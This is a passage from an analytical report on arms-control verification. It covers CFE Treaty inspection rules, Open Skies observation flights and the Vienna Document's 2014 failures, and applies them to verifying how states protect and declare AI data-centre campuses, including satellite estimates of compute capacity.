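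At the airport, escorts examine the team's equipment. Inspectors may bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures, torches, compasses, passive night-vision devices and laptops, and the escorts can impound anything that might serve another purpose. The team must then wait between one and 16 hours before naming the site. Once it does, the host may spend up to six hours preparing but must deliver the inspectors within nine hours of their choice, unless the site is remote or mountainous.

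On arrival, the inspectors receive a diagram showing the perimeter, the entrances, the main buildings and roads, and the area that belongs to each unit. They have half an hour to pick a unit, and then receive a briefing of up to an hour on its weapons and where they are. If the numbers differ from the last declaration, the escorts must explain the difference. They must say where any missing tanks are, and where any extra ones came from, when they arrived and how long they will stay. If more than 15 per cent of the declared weapons are absent, the team can then go to the place where the host says they are.

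The inspection starts by 11.30 p.m. Up to nine inspectors take part, in as many as three groups, on foot or in vehicles. At sites of at least 20 square kilometres, they can normally ask for an hour in a helicopter. They may spend up to 48 hours at the site, but a trip with a single inspection may last only 48 hours from landing to the return to the airport. Each further inspection adds 36 hours. This team must therefore be back at the airport by noon on Thursday. If the return journey takes nine hours, it will have had 29 hours at the base.

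Before leaving, the inspectors write a standard report of the weapons they saw. The escorts can add comments and must countersign within an hour. If the two sides cannot settle a question of fact, the inspectors record it in the report as an "ambiguity", with the host's answer and any photographs. Each government keeps a copy, so both have the same record of any dispute.

### What the host could keep closed

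Inspectors could go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged only to a different listed unit. They could enter any building, or part of one, where treaty weapons were normally present, but the host could keep much of the rest closed.

The CFE Treaty most often limited inspectors' access by door width. Escorts could refuse entry to rooms that people could reach only through personnel doors no more than two metres wide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains the figure. The smallest towed gun under the treaty is wider than two metres when assembled, and the negotiators calculated that the smallest tanks and combat aircraft could not get through such a door either. Some small mortars could, but the treaty left that gap because inspectors might otherwise have used the search for a mortar as an excuse to go through every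 room on the base.

By similar reasoning, escorts could keep a container shut if any one of its dimensions was under two metres. A photograph in the Kaiserslautern American's *Maintaining post-Cold War treaty on Ramstein* shows a sergeant at the American air base measuring a container's width during a practice inspection.

Hosts could also cover individual items of sensitive equipment and declare sensitive points. Under the annex, the number and extent of these points "should be as limited as possible". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*, which comes from a history of the American inspection agency, sensitive points included communications centres and stores of special weapons. Hosts also often declared prisons sensitive, although the prisons had nothing to do with national security.

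If the escorts did not open a sensitive point, covered object or closed container to inspectors, they had to state whether it held treaty weapons and, if so, how many and of what type. They then had to "display or declare" the weapons and take steps to satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. The Federation of American Scientists points out in its commentary that, in practice, a host could always choose to declare, which meant repeating what it had just said. The duty to satisfy the inspectors was therefore the more important requirement. A host could fulfil it by, for example, showing that the space was less than two metres high.

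The rule was weakest when the host said that a closed space held no treaty weapons, because the escorts then had no duty to convince the inspectors. Inspectors could only record an ambiguity and ask for a clarification, and the treaty did not define what counted as a clarification. This gap was tolerable for tanks, since an army would struggle to hide enough of them in closed rooms to matter, but it would be serious at an AI site, where a rival would worry most about computing that the owner said did not exist.

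Arms-control specialists call inspection under limits like these "managed access". The two-metre door rule let inspectors skip most of a base and miss little, because nearly everything they had come to count was too big to fit through a smaller door. An AI agreement could not copy this rule, because a rack of servers fits through an ordinary office door and a single chip fits in a pocket.

An agreement could instead set the threshold by electricity supply, because large numbers of advanced chips need heavy cables and a lot of cooling. The owner could close any room supplied with less than one megawatt, a thousandth of the example campus's power, but would have to open or account for the others. Hiding a quarter of the campus's chips would then take about 250 closed rooms.

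### Hardened aircraft shelters

Many air forces keep aircraft in hardened shelters, which are thick-walled hangars built to survive bombing. Their doors are far wider than two metres, so under the ordinary rule inspectors could have walked into all of them. Paragraph 25 of the annex's section VI gave the host more protection, in three steps:

- Inspectors had the right to look into a shelter to see whether it held treaty weapons and, if so, how many and of what type.
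- They could go inside only if the escorts agreed.
- If the escorts refused, the inspectors could require the host to bring any treaty weapons out and display them.

Inspectors could learn only what the treaty counted. They could confirm that an aircraft was an F-16 but could not demand access to find out whether it was an A or a C model, because the treaty did not list F-16 models separately.

This was stricter than the rule for sensitive points, since a host that kept inspectors out of a shelter could not just repeat its declaration. The host had to either let the inspectors inside or tow its aircraft out, and they would see the aircraft either way. An AI agreement should try to keep this feature. The rule also shows that states accepted some foreign access to structures they had hardened against attack, while they still regarded one another as possible enemies.

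However, the treaty's rules covered the aircraft but not the shelters. It did not limit the number of shelters or require states to report how thick the walls were, so a state could have hardened every hangar it owned without violating it. A declaration of protective measures would instead focus on the structures. For the buried hall at the example campus, inspectors would mainly need to confirm that the hall exists and is about as large as its owner says. That is easier than counting aircraft, because nobody can move the hall before the inspectors arrive. Confirming how much of the campus's computing is inside would be harder.

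### An argument over where a site ended

The most contentious issue for American inspectors in the first months was the boundary of a declared site. Under the treaty, a site extended to its outermost natural or man-made boundary, including common areas that did not belong to any one unit. In August 1992, some former Soviet states began to draw a separate "site" around each unit and leave out the common areas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* describes a dormitory with its left side in one declared site and its right side in another.

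The change made cheating easier. Previously, inspectors named the base when they were at the airport and chose the unit after they reached the base, so the unit had about an hour to prepare. Once each unit was its own site, naming the site also identified the unit, and the host had six to nine hours. In that time it could move weapons across a road into a different site, where the inspectors had no right to look.

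On 4 September 1992, Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz led an American team to a motorised rifle regiment at Novyy in Russia to challenge the practice. He brought a map made from overhead photography and several pages of prepared Russian text. The Russian diagram used roads well inside the fence as the boundary. After two or three hours of discussion, the Russian escort chief contacted Moscow and then refused to change the diagram. Karcz carried out the inspection and recorded an ambiguity, one of eight that American teams declared on the subject in the first four months.

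The American ambassador raised the dispute on 23 September in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee in Vienna. Russia promised to correct its diagrams, but in October inspectors at Naro-Fominsk were still receiving the old diagrams. The corrections came with the yearly data exchange in December, and later inspections confirmed that Russia was following the rule. Belarus and Ukraine did not do the same.

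The owner of an AI site could similarly, and easily, draw the boundary tightly round the computing halls, leaving out the air-defence battery on army land next door and the fuel tanks on an energy company's plot. All of the declaration's figures for the site itself might still be true. The CFE definition partly addresses this problem, because a declared site also included "associated territory", such as firing ranges and storage areas, where the unit's weapons were routinely present. An AI agreement could define a site to include any land with computing, power supply or protective measures that serve the campus, whoever owns it.

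The dispute also suggests that such an agreement would need a standing committee. Satellite images gave the Americans a strong case at Novyy, but the escorts still did not let the inspectors through. Russia gave way only after repeated inspections and talks in Vienna.

### The example campus under CFE rules

A CFE-style team would have clear advantages over the three Vienna Document visitors. It would have up to nine people and more than a day at the campus. The host would get only nine hours' notice of which site the team had chosen, compared with about five days for an evaluation visit. The table applies the access rules to the five protective measures.

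| Protective measure | What inspectors could do | What they could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fences and guards | Walk the perimeter and compare it with the site diagram | The fences, and the guards on duty |
| 2. Air defence | Count the launchers and note their type, with sensitive electronics covered | Number and type |
| 3. Buried computing hall | Look in from the entrance and examine the power supply and cooling outside | That it exists, its approximate size and, roughly, its share of the chips |
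| 4. Power for 30 days | Count the generators, measure the tanks and read the fuel gauges | Nearly all of it |
| 5. Isolated networks and access to model weights | Nothing useful | Nothing |

Inspecting the air-defence battery would be closest to what CFE inspectors did. Nine hours might be enough for the owner to drive some launchers away, but under the treaty's rule on missing weapons the owner would have to say where they had gone, and the team could follow them. The rule on extra weapons would help with emergency deployments. If the owner had declared four launchers and the team found eight, the escorts would have to explain when the other four had arrived and how long they would stay.

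The fuel is even easier to check, because the owner could not hide or build a tank farm for 180 million litres in nine hours. The owner could keep the tanks half empty, so inspectors would need to read the gauges or, better, measure the depth of the fuel themselves. The host could reasonably bar inspectors from bringing laptops and transmitters near the computing halls.

Isolated networks would be as hard to check under the CFE Treaty as under the Vienna rules, because CFE inspectors could access equipment only as far as they needed to confirm its number and type by eye.

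Some campuses would involve more than one government. American companies are helping to build a phase of Stargate UAE in the Emirates, for example, and a rival might reasonably want to know which of the two states would answer for it. The CFE Treaty dealt with this problem because American troops were based in Germany and other allied countries. Where only American weapons were present, the United States took over the duties of the host. Inspectors could enter a building the United States used on an ally's territory only if an American was among the escorts. An AI agreement could borrow this arrangement, with the territorial state admitting the inspectors and the company's home state joining the escort team, so that neither could blame the other if inspectors were refused entry.

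### What replaces "display it outside"

An air force can tow an aircraft out of a shelter in a few minutes, but removing the servers from a buried computing hall would take weeks. A hall that used 200 megawatts, a fifth of the campus's power, would hold 2,000 racks if each drew 100 kilowatts, and each rack may weigh more than a tonne. Removing them would also stop whatever the chips were doing, so a state could use an inspection rule that required it to sabotage a rival's training run.

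But the rival wants to know whether less than a quarter of the campus's chips are under concrete, as the owner has declared. Inspectors can estimate this without seeing the chips. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computing hall turns into heat, which the owner must remove, so a hall's share of the campus's power and cooling is a fair guide to its share of the computing. At a one-gigawatt campus, a quarter would be 250 megawatts. The owner could show inspectors the transformers, cables and cooling equipment that serve the hall under concrete, with their rated capacity.

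This estimate could be wrong in both directions. Operators install spare equipment, so a hall that uses 200 megawatts may have transformers for 300 or more, and the owner would have to explain the surplus. Newer chips also do more computing for each unit of electricity. An owner who put its best chips in the buried hall and its oldest ones above ground could keep the buried hall below a quarter of the total power while it held well over a quarter of the computing. To deal with this, the declaration could give the share of power and leave out the share of chips, which inspectors would find much harder to check. The rival would get a less direct answer, but the owner could not easily falsify it.

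The right to look in is still useful because inspectors could see from the entrance that the hall contains rows of racks and compare its length and width with the site diagram, while screens hid the labels and cabling. They could also check that no second entrance or unexplained set of cables led to another hall behind it. If the owner refused this, it should have to offer something else of equal value, as the shelter rule required. The most obvious substitute is a reading from the hall's electricity meters over the previous month, taken in the inspectors' presence. Technical methods for checking computers without reading their contents might eventually work better.

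A CFE host could close a space to inspectors by saying that it held nothing the treaty covered. AI sites would need a stricter rule. An owner who closes a basement and says it contains no computing hardware should have to satisfy the inspectors that this is true, for example by showing that only lighting circuits run into it.

### Quotas and the inspections that took place

The treaty required each state to accept a number of inspections equal to a set percentage of its listed units. The figure was 20 per cent for the first 120 days, so that states could check one another's opening declarations. It then fell to 10 per cent a year for three years, while inspectors were also watching states destroy surplus weapons, which they could do without a quota. It returned to 20 per cent for another 120 days, and was 15 per cent a year in the permanent phase that followed.

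No state had to accept more than half of its yearly inspection quota from any one other state. The Federation of American Scientists' commentary notes that this mainly limited the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have used up a single NATO member's quota.

States were also subject to challenge inspections, capped at 15 per cent of the number of declared-site inspections before the permanent phase and 23 per cent during it. These counted towards the main quota. Each covered an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside any declared site, and the host could refuse it.

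Nobody knows exactly how many inspections took place. In May 2012, NATO put the total since 1992 at almost 6,000, while the Arms Control Association gives both some 6,000 through 2008 and "more than 4,000" on the same page. One reason is that there was no central record of Eastern states' inspections until June 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even the lowest figure shows that foreign inspection of military bases became routine.

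The United States did keep full records of its own. Between July 1992 and March 1996, it led 116 declared-site inspections and 16 challenge inspections. Challenge inspections were about 12 per cent of the total, close to the 15 per cent that hosts were supposed to accept at the time. Only one of them, in Belarus, took place in the opening period.

### Six inspections for 40 sites

If each of the state's 40 AI sites counts as one listed unit, a 15 per cent quota would mean six inspections a year, compared with one under the Vienna Document. Under the 50 per cent rule, a single rival could carry out only three of them, and the rest would go to other states.

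The Vienna calculation extends easily to several years. With *N* declared sites, *m* false declarations and *v* inspections a year as before, and inspectors making a fresh random choice each year, the chance of finding at least one false declaration in *y* years is:

1 − [C(*N* − *m*, *v*) ÷ C(*N*, *v*)]ʸ

When only one site is false, this reduces to 1 − (1 − *v*/*N*)ʸ. Six inspections a year over five years give 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent.

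| Case | Six inspections a year | Three inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One false site, one year | 15% | 7.5% |
| Three false sites, one year | 39% | 21% |
| One false site, five years | 56% | 32% |
| Three false sites, five years | 92% | 70% |

These odds are poor if one hidden hall could decide the outcome. A rival relying on its own three inspections would have about a one in three chance of finding it in five years, and a breakout might take only weeks or months. The odds are much better against a state that cheats at several sites. That probably matters for deterrence too, since a government planning this would have to expect inspectors to find one of the false declarations.

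Inspectors could improve their chance of finding a false declaration by not returning to sites they had already seen. Six new sites a year would cover 30 of the 40 in five years, giving a 75 per cent chance of finding a single false one. But the host would know which sites would not be inspected again, and could safely add an undeclared battery or hall at any of them. It would be better to keep some repeat visits, even though they lower the chance of catching a false declaration that stays at one site.

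The 50 per cent rule is a poor fit for AI. In Europe it protected small states from a large neighbour, whereas an AI quota should favour the rivals it is meant to reassure. The rule would make no sense between only two states. The CFE parties' 1999 revision of the treaty, which never came into force, would have raised the inspection quota to 20 per cent. For 40 sites that is eight inspections a year, the same number that seemed a sensible minimum under the Vienna rules.

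The treaty's limits on trips allowed one team to make three inspections in five days and all six in nine and a half days. Russian teams used this in 1992 to inspect ten American sites in two trips, which saved money because the inspecting state paid for travel to and from the host country. American teams visited only one or two sites at a time, mostly because NATO had given each member three-day slots. For AI sites, spreading the inspections over the year would be worth the extra air fares.

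### Sites that are not on the list

All of these figures concern sites that the state has declared, so an inspector at one of the 40 campuses would not find an undeclared 41st. The CFE Treaty addressed this problem with challenge inspections, limited to 23 per cent of the inspection quota. For a quota of six, that is 1.38, which rounds down to one a year. If the host accepted it, five inspections would remain for the declared sites.

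Suppose a rival's satellites show a large excavation in hills 30 kilometres from the example campus. Under the CFE procedure, the rival's team could land, draw a boundary round an area of up to 65 square kilometres and name the building it wanted to see. The host would have two hours to accept or refuse. If it refused, it would have to give "all reasonable assurance" that no treaty weapons were there, and the refusal would not count against the rival's quota. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, a state that kept refusing could be said to be acting in bad faith, and each state should accept at least one such inspection a year.

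A right of refusal is hard to avoid. The excavation could be a command bunker or a missile base, and no nuclear-armed state would agree to open every secret site that a rival thought might contain computers. The host could still reassure inspectors by showing them the power lines into the area or agreeing to a flight over it. A hall big enough to matter for a breakout needs hundreds of megawatts and a way to get rid of the heat, so a site with no substation, generators or cooling is probably not an AI site.

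The rules for deciding which sites are declared also matter. Naval infantry units had weapons that counted towards the CFE limits, but their bases were not declared sites, so inspectors could reach them only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. An AI agreement that covered commercial data centres but not those of the armed forces or intelligence services would have the same gap, and the excluded centres would be the obvious place for a government to prepare a breakout.

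## Open Skies: observation flights over a rival's territory

A challenge inspection can start only after somebody has noticed a suspicious excavation. Members of the Treaty on Open Skies could look for one by flying over each other's whole territory with cameras. President Eisenhower proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in July 1955, before observation satellites existed, but the Soviets rejected them as legalised espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test how far Soviet openness went. According to *The Open Skies Treaty*, a 2000 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in February 1990, and the United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002, once Russia and Belarus had ratified it.

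The treaty covered far more territory than the other two instruments, including all of the United States and Russia, so observation flights could have passed over an AI campus in Texas or Siberia. China never joined, and the United States and Russia have since left.

### From notice to shared film

Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), a government that wants to fly must give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. The notice includes the team's names, the aircraft and the flight's approximate distance, but not the route. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will supply the aircraft itself.

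If the visitors bring their own aircraft, the host first checks that the sensors are still covered, because nobody may take pictures on the way in. The host can then inspect the aircraft, but must finish at least four hours before take-off.

The visitors hand over their mission plan, with the route and altitude, at least 24 hours before the flight. The host has four hours to accept it or propose changes. It can propose changes only if the weather is unsafe, an airfield is unusable, or the plan breaks the treaty's rules. No change may put any point of the territory out of reach. If the route crosses airspace that the host has closed as dangerous, such as over a firing range, the host must stop the activity, work around it, or suggest another height, route or time. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the visitors submitted the plan, the visitors can cancel the flight without it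 counting against their quota.

The host can place two monitors and an interpreter on a visiting aircraft, plus one monitor for each sensor station. The crew may not circle a point or cross the same point twice, which stops them from concentrating on a single site. The flight must end within 96 hours of the team's arrival. The crew may not transmit any data from the air, and both sides watch the film and tapes being sealed. The host receives a copy, and any other member can ask for one.

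The host's right to supply the aircraft came out of a bargain with the Soviet Union, which had at first wanted to keep large areas closed. In November 1991, it offered to open all of its territory if flights over it used Soviet aircraft with Soviet sensors, to ensure that no hidden equipment was on board. NATO members preferred their own aircraft but accepted. To prevent abuse, a host that supplied the aircraft had to fit every permitted type of sensor, generally at the best quality allowed, and the visitors could inspect the sensors before take-off. An AI agreement could use the same trade, in which the host controls the instrument and the visitor decides where to point it.

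The treaty's annex on *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* set the number of flights each member had to accept each year, including 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. No state could fly more than half of another's quota. Actual use was lower. In the first distribution, the United States was allotted eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which were allotted four over the United States. Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, or a little over 80 a year.

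Flights can cover many more sites than ground visits. The longest route permitted over the United States was 4,900 kilometres, and the cameras could cover up to 50 kilometres on each side. Suppose one flight passes ten of the state's 40 AI sites. Eight flights a year would then photograph every site twice, while eight ground visits would reach only a fifth of them. A rival that flew 21 times a year, half of a quota of 42, would photograph each site about every ten weeks.

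### What the sensors could show at the campus

The treaty allowed four kinds of sensor, each with a limit on ground resolution, roughly the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it would show at the example campus |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 centimetres | Fence lines, launchers, excavations, generators, fans on cooling units |
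| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Much the same, plus moving vehicles |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Which cooling units, generators and transformers are warm, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 metres | Buildings and earthworks, at night and through cloud |

These limits were a compromise too. NATO had wanted cameras that could resolve 7.5 centimetres, as well as instruments to sample the air for traces of chemical weapons production. The Soviet Union wanted a 30-centimetre limit and no sensors other than cameras. The treaty set the limit at 30 centimetres but also allowed infrared and radar sensors. American officials described the result as good enough to tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another.

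Members could check each other's figures themselves. Before an aircraft type could fly, up to 40 people from other states could spend up to three eight-hour periods examining it and its sensors. The crew then flew over a target of black and white bars, and the narrowest bar visible in the pictures determined how low the aircraft could fly with its cameras on.

At the example campus, observers could easily confirm the double fence from the camera images, but not the number of guards. They could count the four launchers if the launchers were in the open. But the host would know the flight route at least 24 hours ahead and could park a launcher in a shed. Under the CFE Treaty, the host gets nine hours' notice of the chosen site.

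The fuel is a better target, since analysts can measure a tank's width from above and work out its height from its shadow. Infrared images may also show how full the tanks are, because liquid warms and cools more slowly than the air above it.

A hall buried under concrete and earth would appear as a mound, but its cooling equipment would be nearby, and an infrared scanner could show whether that equipment was running. If the equipment also cooled halls above ground, the images would not show how much of the heat came from the buried hall.

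No sensor on the list could see inside the buried hall or show whether the training network had an outside connection. The roof's thickness would also be hard to judge once earth covered it.

### Watching a hall before its roof goes on

The best time to photograph a buried hall is during construction, before it is covered. For a few months, the floor, walls, cable trenches and openings for cooling pipes are visible from above.

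The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly finds that satellite images of ordinary data centres are generally better for following construction than for following a finished site, where little changes except the cars. Images of the foundations might let analysts estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold. For a buried hall, that estimate would help a rival check the declared share of the chips.

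The study also compared companies' statements with the images. Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an owner's account of its own site needs checking.

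In the second case, a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 photographed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis. The site's owner, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had been offered permits for 15 temporary ones. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Turbines supply independent power, the fourth protective measure at the example campus, and here a single flight was enough to reveal the excess.

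The frequency of flights therefore matters. If a buried hall stays uncovered for four months during construction, a rival that flies over each site every ten weeks will photograph it at least once. With only two flights a year, the rival could miss that stage. Six weeks' notice of construction, as in the Vienna Document, would let the rival time its flights.

### What satellites already show: the Horinger example

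Anyone with a modest budget can now do much of this with commercial satellite images. They cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses such images to estimate the size of data centres around the world.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how. Analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and measure the fans. Images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less help a lot at this stage, because they show the number of fans on each unit. The calculation is:

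IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. According to Epoch AI's own analysis, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably does not hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

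The images also gave clues about whether the buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, caused by movement. Three buildings were in use, and the fourth looked finished but showed no signs of operation.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page dates land clearing to October 2023 and lists the first building as operating by June 2025. The page lists only seven high-resolution images, yet Epoch AI could date most of the main stages to within a few months. A declaration that construction had started in 2025 would have been easy to disprove.

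The number of chips is much less certain. After allowing for racks that were not in use, Epoch AI put the operating buildings at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They had to infer the chip types from Huawei's sales because photographs of the roofs don't show the chips inside.

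Errors of this size would matter at the example campus. Suppose an analyst estimated that the buried hall used 200 megawatts, under the declared limit of 250 megawatts, a quarter of the campus total. With an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 143 to 280 megawatts. The images would support the declaration without proving it, and the rival would still want to see the transformers. The images would be good enough to reveal a hall using 500 megawatts.

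The method can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power, but a state that wanted to hide computing could still pay for it.

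Finding undeclared sites is harder than measuring known ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centres from others and may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by their cooling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is more hopeful, and suggests training software to pick out likely sites from images, as researchers have done for nuclear facilities. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report or a company announcement, then checks the images. By its own estimate, its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent, partly because it deliberately concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, but they would have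 no press report to lead them to a hidden 41st site.

### Whether flights still add anything

There was already a strong case in 2000 that satellites had made the flights redundant. The Congressional Research Service reported that most observers expected the treaty to add little to what Washington and Moscow knew about each other, since both had sophisticated satellites. Commercial satellite images now have a resolution similar to that of treaty photographs. The treaty measured resolution by the narrowest bar a person could pick out, which usually takes more than one pixel, so a treaty photograph would be a little sharper than a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. That is a small gain for the trouble of admitting a foreign aircraft, and a satellite can also photograph the site again the following week.

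Infrared is an exception, because commercial thermal images from orbit are much coarser than the 50 centimetres that the treaty allowed. Heat is one of the few signs of what a buried hall is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. An aircraft flies over too briefly to show that, but it could show which cooling units were hot at the time. Aircraft could also fly below cloud, as long as they stayed above the minimum height for their cameras.

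A better argument for flights is that their pictures are harder to dismiss. If a rival publishes a satellite picture of an undeclared bunker, the owner can call it old, mislabelled or fake, and convincing fakes are now easy to make. An Open Skies picture came from a sensor that both sides had tested, on a flight with both sides aboard, and each side had a copy of the data. The owner would have to dispute what the picture meant rather than whether it was authentic. That would help most when the rival has to convince other governments, or does not want to reveal how good its own satellites are.

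Another argument is equal access. The American negotiator John Hawes said that for most members the flights would be the first chance to collect hard information of this kind themselves. Commercial images have made this argument much weaker, but a company can refuse to sell them, and the government that licenses it can tell it to hold them back in a crisis. A country that relied on American companies for pictures of American AI sites might reasonably want another source.

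Observation flights also show that the host government consents to being watched, which satellite images do not. A government that lets a rival's aircraft photograph its most valuable campus takes a visible and slightly uncomfortable step. Refusal is visible too, because the treaty required a host that prohibited a flight to send all members a written explanation within seven days. But consent is weak evidence against a breakout. An owner could accept flights every year and still start a decisive training run in a hall that the cameras could not see into.

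For the United States and China, then, flights would probably have more political value than intelligence value. They would also create a new risk at sites with air defences, where a nervous crew might fire on a foreign aircraft overhead. Having the host's monitors on board would reduce that risk, as would an order to stand down the air defences and switch off any anti-drone jamming for the day.

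### Rules against hiding

Satellites are useful only if the other side does not hide what they are meant to observe. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on national technical means, such as satellites, with no inspections. The two governments therefore agreed on rules to protect these means of verification.

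Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification and from using deliberate concealment to impede verification. The first rule prohibited blinding or attacking the satellites that checked compliance. The second had a large exception: it did not require changes to current construction practices. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, kept both rules but exempted weather shelters and the usual covers at missile bases from the second.

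The reason for those exceptions goes back to the 1970s, when the United States put shelters over some of its missile silos to protect construction work from the weather. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid what was going on, and the United States eventually made them smaller.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that commitments like those in the START treaties could make remote sensing of data centres more effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) borrows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's language on non-interference for its draft agreement. That agreement would halt dangerous AI development, a far bigger undertaking than declaring how AI sites are protected, but the clause would work equally well in a more modest agreement.

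Copying the 1972 wording would not be enough for AI sites. Burying a computing hall conceals it, but the owner could say that pouring a roof over it is ordinary construction practice. A rule for AI sites would have to let the owner bury the hall only after leaving it open to the sky for an agreed time.

Such a rule might have four parts:

- The owner says in its construction notice when the floor and walls will be finished.
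- It then leaves the structure uncovered for 14 days, with no nets, sheeting or temporary roof.
- It may use small weather shelters, up to an agreed size, if it declares them and moves them during the 14 days.
- Neither side may dazzle, jam or otherwise interfere with the satellites that are watching.

The fourteen-day pause is a guess, but a rough calculation supports it. If a satellite passes once a day and the sky is clear on three days in ten, the chance of at least one clear picture is 1 − 0.7¹⁴, or more than 99 per cent. The real figure would be lower because bad weather tends to last, though radar satellites could partly make up for this. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so the pause would add less than 3 per cent to the schedule. It could be shorter if a rival's aircraft had already taken its pictures.

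An owner under threat of attack might not want to leave a half-built hall exposed, but an empty hall is a poor target because the expensive equipment has not arrived. The rule could also expire when the owner installs the first chips.

A rule against covers would not help with tunnels, such as those at the mountain sites Emirati officials considered, because the halls would never be open to the sky. The owner would still have to put the excavated rock somewhere, though. A hall of 10,000 square metres, ten metres high, would produce 100,000 cubic metres of solid rock, which might swell to 150,000 once broken up. That would make a heap five metres deep over three hectares. An agreement could require the owner to leave the rock in the open near the entrance until the other side had measured it. Otherwise, a rival would have to rely on observing the trucks, power lines and cooling equipment,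 or on the specialised methods that intelligence agencies already use to detect underground construction.

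## How the Vienna Document failed between 2014 and 2022

In February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise, a readiness drill that troops are not told about beforehand. It involved Russia's Western and Central military districts and its airborne forces, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Rehearsals for war*. Under paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document, Russia did not have to give its neighbours advance notice. Anthony writes in *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe* that the exercise appears to have positioned forces that later helped seize Crimea, and to have hidden the movement of special forces and paratroopers onto the peninsula.

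### Visits and inspections in 2014

Ukraine responded by inviting military visitors from every member state under paragraph 18. At first, 18 states sent 35 unarmed officers, according to OSCE (2014), and the group later grew to 56 people from 30 states. On 6 March the visitors drove to the Armyansk crossing into Crimea, where OSCE's *Attempt to visit Crimea aborted at Armyansk crossing* (2014) describes two checkpoints, one Ukrainian and the other held by "unidentified military personnel". Two days later, somebody fired warning shots during the group's third attempt to enter (The Moscow Times, *Shots Fired as OSCE Mission Refused Entry to Crimea*, 2014), and the visitors went back to Kherson. They concluded that they could not dispel concerns about military activity in Crimea.

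Inspectors could still go to Russia in 2014, but it had to accept only three inspections and two evaluation visits. Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* explains that Latvia and Switzerland each used an inspection on large Russian manoeuvres in the north-west, and that other states had also used both evaluation visits. That left one inspection for the Ukrainian border, where Russia had an estimated 40,000 troops, and Ukraine used it in the Belgorod and Kursk regions. For an AI agreement, this suggests reserving part of the yearly quota, perhaps two of the eight visits proposed for the 40 sites, for use after a state fails to answer a question.

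On 28 March the United States asked Russia why the troops were there, how long they would stay, what their strength was, and which units they belonged to. Russia refused to attend consultations, calling the request anti-Russian, and said its activities did not require notification. In *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, Baer (2014), the American ambassador to the OSCE, replied that the numbers did cross the thresholds, and that a state can ask about unusual activity whether or not it crosses them. The American reading seems right, since paragraph 16 sets no minimum number of troops.

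Separatists in Sloviansk, in eastern Ukraine, seized a German-led inspection team in late April 2014 and held it until 3 May. Schmidt explains in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management* that the separatists feared the inspectors would collect intelligence on their positions. The Vienna Document binds only governments, so it did not oblige the separatists to respect the inspectors' rights.

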